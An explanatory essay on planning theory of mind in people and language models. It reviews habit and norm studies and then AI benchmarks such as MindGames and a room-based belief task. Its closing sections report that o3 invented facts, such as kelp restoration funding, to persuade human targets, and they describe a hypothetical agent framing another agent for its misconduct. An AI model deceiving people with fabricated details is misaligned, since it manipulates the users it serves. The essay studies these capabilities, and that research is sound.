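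Brain regions involved in theory of mind are also active when people choose words for a partner in a cooperative game or invent misleading clues for an opponent. When people spontaneously deceive someone for a reward, areas that help with effortful choices between responses, such as the lateral prefrontal cortex, become active too. This fits the idea that planning draws on theory of mind and adds an effortful search through the options.

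Activity in the same brain region during prediction and intervention tasks doesn't prove that people use the same model for both. The region might do different calculations in the two tasks, or people might predict the other person's reaction without using that prediction to choose an action. Studies that directly compare prediction with intervention could help, but in 2022 Ho and colleagues described such comparisons as understudied. They also noted that the existing tasks offer few possible actions, so participants hardly have to search for a good one.

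### People who act from habit

A man who knows about a shortcut may still drive home the old way out of habit. His perceptions, beliefs and desires alone don't explain this choice. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg, Cushman and colleagues, 2016) examines whether people allow for such habits in others.

In one scenario, a new employee learns that his office doorknob works if he turns it clockwise, but that the door gets stuck if he turns it the other way. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average answer was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. In the second case, participants therefore leaned towards expecting him to jam the door, even though he knew how the knob worked and had no reason to jam it. In a further experiment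 with the counter-clockwise knobs at home, the average was 33 when he was in a hurry and turned the knob at once, but 64 when he hesitated first. Participants also blamed him less for trapping a colleague in the office when habit could explain his mistake.

People don't always expect others to act out of habit, though. After watching someone take the same road home eight times, 86 per cent of participants still expected him to take a new shortcut as soon as it opened. Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute habits to others less often than they should.

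These results count against the idea that people model others purely as rational planners, as inverse planning usually assumes. They are less of a problem for the planning account, because a causal model can include habit as another cause of action. Knowing about habits may even lead to better interventions. Warning the new employee again would do little, since he already believes the warning, but a bright sticker on the doorknob might make him stop and think. Participants only predicted, explained and judged the employee's actions, so the experiments did not test whether people use their knowledge of habits when they decide how to influence someone.

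### Holding people to shared norms

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki also reject the view that talk of beliefs and desires is mainly for prediction, but they don't think it is mainly for planning either. In *Mind-making practices* (2015), McGeer argues that people use it to hold themselves and one another to shared norms about what to believe on given evidence, what to want and how to act. McGeer compares this to chess. If your opponent moves a rook diagonally, you tell him that rooks can't do that, rather than revise your theory of which rules he is following. Chess players can predict one another's moves fairly well, but only because they have all learned to play by the same rules.

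In a keynote abstract for ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, Zawidzki argues that prediction would need this kind of help because what someone does depends on a whole network of beliefs and desires. The same thing can frighten one person and leave another indifferent, depending on what they know about it. Any behaviour we observe is therefore compatible with endlessly many combinations of thoughts. Zawidzki (2013), in the book *Mindshaping*, proposes that people deal with this by making one another easier to interpret, through imitation, teaching and conformity to norms. Zawidzki and Tison (2025), in *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, add the stories people tell about who they are, which they then try to live up to.

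The problem affects planners as much as forecasters. Grace can rely on Harold to believe her about the T-shirts partly because people in offices generally believe their colleagues about such things. So the planning account could include the idea that norms make other people simple enough to plan for.

The two views differ on what people do when they disagree. Suppose Harold saw the truck in the south lot ten minutes ago and still says he is going north for lunch. A planner would look for the action most likely to change his belief. On McGeer's view, Grace is more likely to ask him how he can think that when he has just seen the truck. Harold may answer that the driver said he was about to move it, in which case Grace should change her mind. Asking for reasons leaves her open to this correction in a way that a planner who has already decided what Harold should believe is not.

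People can influence one another with or without predicting the effect. Children who copy the adults around them come to think more like those adults, even if nobody planned it. Ildikó Király holds in an ESPP abstract that imitation and teaching allow people to cooperate without paying attention to one another's thoughts. This may be true of young children, but the adults in the jumper-tile experiment seem to have considered what their partner would infer.

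Critics doubt that mindshaping can come before mindreading, the ability to work out what others think. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* points out that Zawidzki's theory requires mindshaping to be independent of mindreading. Grace's question is hard to reconcile with that requirement, since she can't object to Harold's belief unless she knows that he holds it. Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, argues that each depends on the other and neither is primary. Norms also can't explain all influence. Grace's lie about the T-shirts works because Harold and Luke don't know what she is trying to do, so she isn't holding either of them to a standard.

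McGeer's best evidence is that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. McGeer argues that if non-autistic people had a general-purpose theory of what causes behaviour, they should be able to use it to understand autistic people. But they find autistic people about as hard to understand as autistic people find them. Defenders of the planning account can answer that a causal model learned from one group of people may be wrong about another. But defenders who give this answer concede a good deal to McGeer and Zawidzki, because it means the model works best on people who have come to think alike.

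## What the account implies for AI systems

The review by Ho, Saxe and Cushman is about people and uses AI mainly as a source of planning methods. Other researchers have worked out its implications for language models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Its ideas also matter for systems that learn their goals by watching people.

### Learning from people who are teaching

An AI system that infers what a person wants from her actions relies on a form of inverse planning, and its designers usually assume that she acts only for the physical effects. But people adapt their behaviour to how they think a system works, as Ho and Thomas Griffiths point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021). In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan describe a robot that knows it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is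 allowed, someone who is just walking takes either route equally often. So if the robot starts with even odds, sees her take the pavement and assumes she is just walking, it should still think there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. But someone who was teaching the robot would have walked on the grass if she could, so the robot should conclude that the grass is forbidden.

Rewards can mislead a system in a similar way. Standard reinforcement learning treats a reward as an amount to maximise, but people training a learner use rewards more as signals that it is heading in the right direction. Two experiments with virtual animals in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* support this. A system that maximised praise might keep going back to repeat a step that had earned it. People also adjust rewards to the learner. In one study that Ho and Griffiths describe, people rewarded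 a beginner generously for a fairly good move but gave an expert little or nothing for it.

Assuming that everyone is teaching can mislead a robot. If the woman took the pavement only because it was nearer, a robot that expects teaching will wrongly rule out the grass. Milli and Dragan proved that, when the person and the robot share a goal, mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is never better than mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour. They then used demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment described earlier. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected no teaching did slightly better, though the difference was not significant. They suspect this is because people vary in how much they teach.

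### How MindGames works

Researchers have mostly asked the reverse question about language models, whether they can plan changes to a person's beliefs. Language models can answer written versions of the false belief task, but small changes to the story have often led them to wrong answers. Prediction alone could be enough to pass that task, so Moore, Cooper and colleagues built a game called MindGames, in which a player has to change somebody's choice (*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, 2025).

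The player, or persuader, wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave alone each of three things, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. In the game below, the proposals concern AI policy and the target likes all three things, so it gains a point for each one a proposal raises and loses a point for each one it lowers. The four missing facts, marked with a star, come from an example by Moore and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

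| Proposal | Development speed | Safety and control | Public trust | Target's total at first | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1* | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1* | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | −1* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C, but the persuader wants it to choose A. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A. Revealing only the fact about A is not enough, because A then ties with C and the target stays with C. If the persuader also reveals the two facts about B, the target chooses B, so the persuader can succeed only by revealing some facts and withholding others.

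Luck rarely wins this game. Suppose a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, and loses if either fact about B slips out. The chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both losing facts, and the bracket is the chance that both winning facts come up among the remaining seven. The result peaks at about 7.5 per cent, when *n* is 6.

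The game has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants. In the hidden version, the persuader has to find out by asking.

### People and o3 as persuaders

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. It always chose the proposal that best fitted its values and the facts it had, so rhetoric could not sway it. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. The people played about 200 games of each version between them, and o3 played about the same number.

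People won 29 per cent of the hidden games, while o3 won 6 per cent, no better than chance. In the revealed games, people won 22 per cent and o3 won 65 per cent. People thus gained nothing from seeing the target's mental states, although some won every game they played and others won none. Like o3, the earlier OpenAI model o1-preview (September 2024) did well in the revealed games, winning 78 per cent, but did not clearly beat chance in the hidden ones.

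In the average hidden game, people asked about the bot's knowledge or values more often than o3 did (6.1 times versus 4.7) and made fewer disclosures (2.5 versus 5.3). In one of these games, the bot disliked both faster development and greater public trust, but o3 sent three messages praising them before checking whether the bot liked either.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In the second experiment, the targets received values and a bonus for acting on them. In the third, they acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

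| Target | Version | People won | o3 won | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% | Yes |
| Bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% | Yes |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% | No |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% | Yes |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% | No |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% | Yes, but borderline after correcting for the number of tests |

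The 94 per cent comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the target did not start with the proposal that best fitted the target's values, which removed more than half of the games in the third experiment. When they put those games back, o3 significantly outperformed people in both versions of that experiment. With or without those games, people's advantage over o3 when the target was a bot disappeared when the target was human.

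### Persuading without a model of the target

Moore and colleagues conclude that people and language models can persuade without using planning theory of mind. As their main evidence, they worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the hidden games of the second experiment, people's and o3's conversations would each have persuaded the bot 2 per cent of the time, far less often than they persuaded the real targets. Both people and o3 also asked the human targets much less than they had asked the bot. In the hidden games of the third experiment, people asked about the target's mental states 1.3 times per game and o3 asked 0.6 times.

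Human targets gave persuaders other ways to win. They volunteered what they cared about, and when two proposals seemed equally good they could do the persuader a favour. They could also change their minds about what mattered, as when o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. This fits Ho and colleagues' concession that habit probably drives much of everyday influence. People seem to plan when a bot can't be persuaded any other way, and otherwise use easier methods.

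However, the comparison with the bot probably understates how much persuaders thought about their targets. The bot registers only whether a proposal raises or lowers something, so the comparison misses details chosen to suit the target. When one target said that the health of the oceans mattered most, o3 described the reefs that would grow around the turbines in its preferred proposal, so it had at least matched its argument to a desire the target had just expressed.

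Moore and colleagues favour the explanation that o3 did so badly with the bot because it has only a predictive model of minds, but they say that their results don't rule out other explanations. o3 may have had trouble planning over several turns or keeping track of what it had learned. It may also have relied on the cooperation that is normal in human conversation, which the bot offered almost none of. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the persuaders' messages for the bot, and in a check of 74 messages it missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something.

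The revealed games are evidence that o3 could work out the effects of changing a belief. To win one, it had to find facts that would move the target to A without moving it on to B, and it did this about three times as often as people. Moore and colleagues hold that a simple rule would be enough for this: targets choose whatever suits them best. But a persuader who applies this rule to several possible sets of facts and picks the set that works is simulating interventions on a belief and comparing them, which is planning by the definitions used so far. However, o3 clearly failed to find out what the bot knew and wanted, a weakness that Moore and colleagues also suggest.

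### Changing beliefs without talking

If o3's weakness was in finding out what others think, language models should do better at a task that doesn't require this. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) devised one in which the player influences what characters believe by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The player puts Olivia and the laptop in the break room, sends her to the cafeteria and only then moves the laptop to reception. Harder goals concern what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combine up to three such demands.

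Slater and colleagues created 120 goals and set each in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. They tested six language models and 40 people, who used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two practice tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human group.

GPT-5's lead over people came entirely from the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. On the 160 tasks with only true beliefs, GPT-5 and people both succeeded nearly nine times in ten. So did Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model that passed only one of the false-belief tasks. A player can probably pass most true-belief tasks by letting everyone see where things really are, so these tasks are a weak test of theory of mind.

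Slater and colleagues also tested the models on a version of each task that consisted of a story and questions about what the characters believed. The table shows the results for false beliefs.

| Player | Released | Answered all the questions | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 77% | 80% |
| People | – | Not tested | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | 48% |
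| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 7% | 0% |

Three models were good at saying what characters believed but much worse at getting characters to hold those beliefs. This supports Ho and colleagues' complaint that tests of prediction can miss what planning requires, although producing a belief also takes more steps, any of which can go wrong. GPT-5 did about equally well at both but often passed one version of a task and failed the other, which would be odd if it used a single reliable model of the characters for both.

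GPT-5's success rate also varied more across the five settings than people's did, and Slater and colleagues suggest that language models may rely more on associations between words than on one general ability. This evidence is weak for GPT-5. On the false-belief tasks, the standard deviation of its success rate across settings was about 4 percentage points, compared with about 2 for people, but each setting had only 88 of these tasks, so chance alone could produce that much variation.

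These results are compatible with those from MindGames. In the hidden version of MindGames, the player has to ask what the target knows and wants. In the task with rooms, the characters go where the player sends them and believe only what they have seen, so the player can work out every belief from its own moves. The characters also have no desires and never act on their beliefs. GPT-5 therefore showed that it could plan using the link from perception to belief, but the task did not test the rest of theory of mind.

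### Predictions and inferences that don't match

Inverse planning uses one model both to infer mental states from actions and to predict actions from mental states. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's inferences about mental states and its predictions of actions are consistent with each other in this way.

Muchovej and colleagues wrote two sets of stories with the same logic. In one, Jason can take fruit from a box beside him or from a basket 50 steps away. In the other, someone at a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. The more distant basket corresponds to the later film, and liking apples or oranges corresponds to liking action or romance. The stories covered every combination of what the containers or screenings offered, what the character believed and what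 the character liked.

In both sets of stories, one about fruit and one about films, GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a simple model of human reasoning than with versions of the model that left out beliefs, desires or costs. However, its predictions for the fruit stories correlated at only 0.48 with those for the matching film stories, when the two should have been almost identical. Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across the two sets (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (0.18). Even within one set, GPT-4o often failed to predict an action from the beliefs and desires it had inferred from that action.

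This tests for a causal model more directly than a game score does, because GPT-4o can pass by giving consistent answers, even if it doesn't reason as people do. But Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and did not give people the same test. People might also fall short of perfect consistency.

All these models are now old, and OpenAI has released several stronger ones since GPT-5. New tests of theory of mind also keep appearing, such as *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) and *Jev-ToM* (2026). There seem to be no published MindGames results for models later than o3. In the task with rooms, the success rate on false beliefs rose from 0 per cent for a model from October 2024 to 80 per cent for one from August 2025, so o3's 6 per cent is a poor guide to what current models can do.

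### Help and manipulation

Many helpful uses of AI involve changing what somebody believes. Slater and colleagues describe an assistant that draws a user's attention to flight data so that the user realises a friend's plane will be late. Tutors and advisers also have to find out what a person already thinks, and o3 did worst at this. An assistant with this weakness may explain something the user already knows or recommend something the user doesn't want. Its designers could reduce the problem by making it ask what the user knows and wants before it gives advice.

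An agent can use the same abilities to deceive. Slater and colleagues imagine one that frames another agent for its own misconduct by leaving some evidence in easy reach and hiding the rest. They find it encouraging that all the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. But the difference was only about 8 percentage points for GPT-5, compared with about 35 for people. The tests measure what a model can do when given a goal, not whether it would choose to deceive anyone.

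Failing a test of planning theory of mind is also no evidence that a model is a weak persuader. In the hidden games, o3 almost never persuaded the bot, but it persuaded about half of the human targets. It may be even more persuasive when it has information about its target's views, which a system might get from someone's past conversations. With targets who had their own values, o3's success rose from 43 to 94 per cent when it had their survey answers, but this rise was not statistically significant once Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back into the analysis.

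o3 sometimes persuaded its targets by making things up. In a game about ocean energy, the proposals specified only whether energy production, marine life and coastal incomes would go up or down. o3 told its target that 2 per cent of the project's revenue would pay to restore kelp beds and coral, and that crews would work outside the spawning season. The target asked several careful questions, got more made-up details in reply, and agreed to the proposal.
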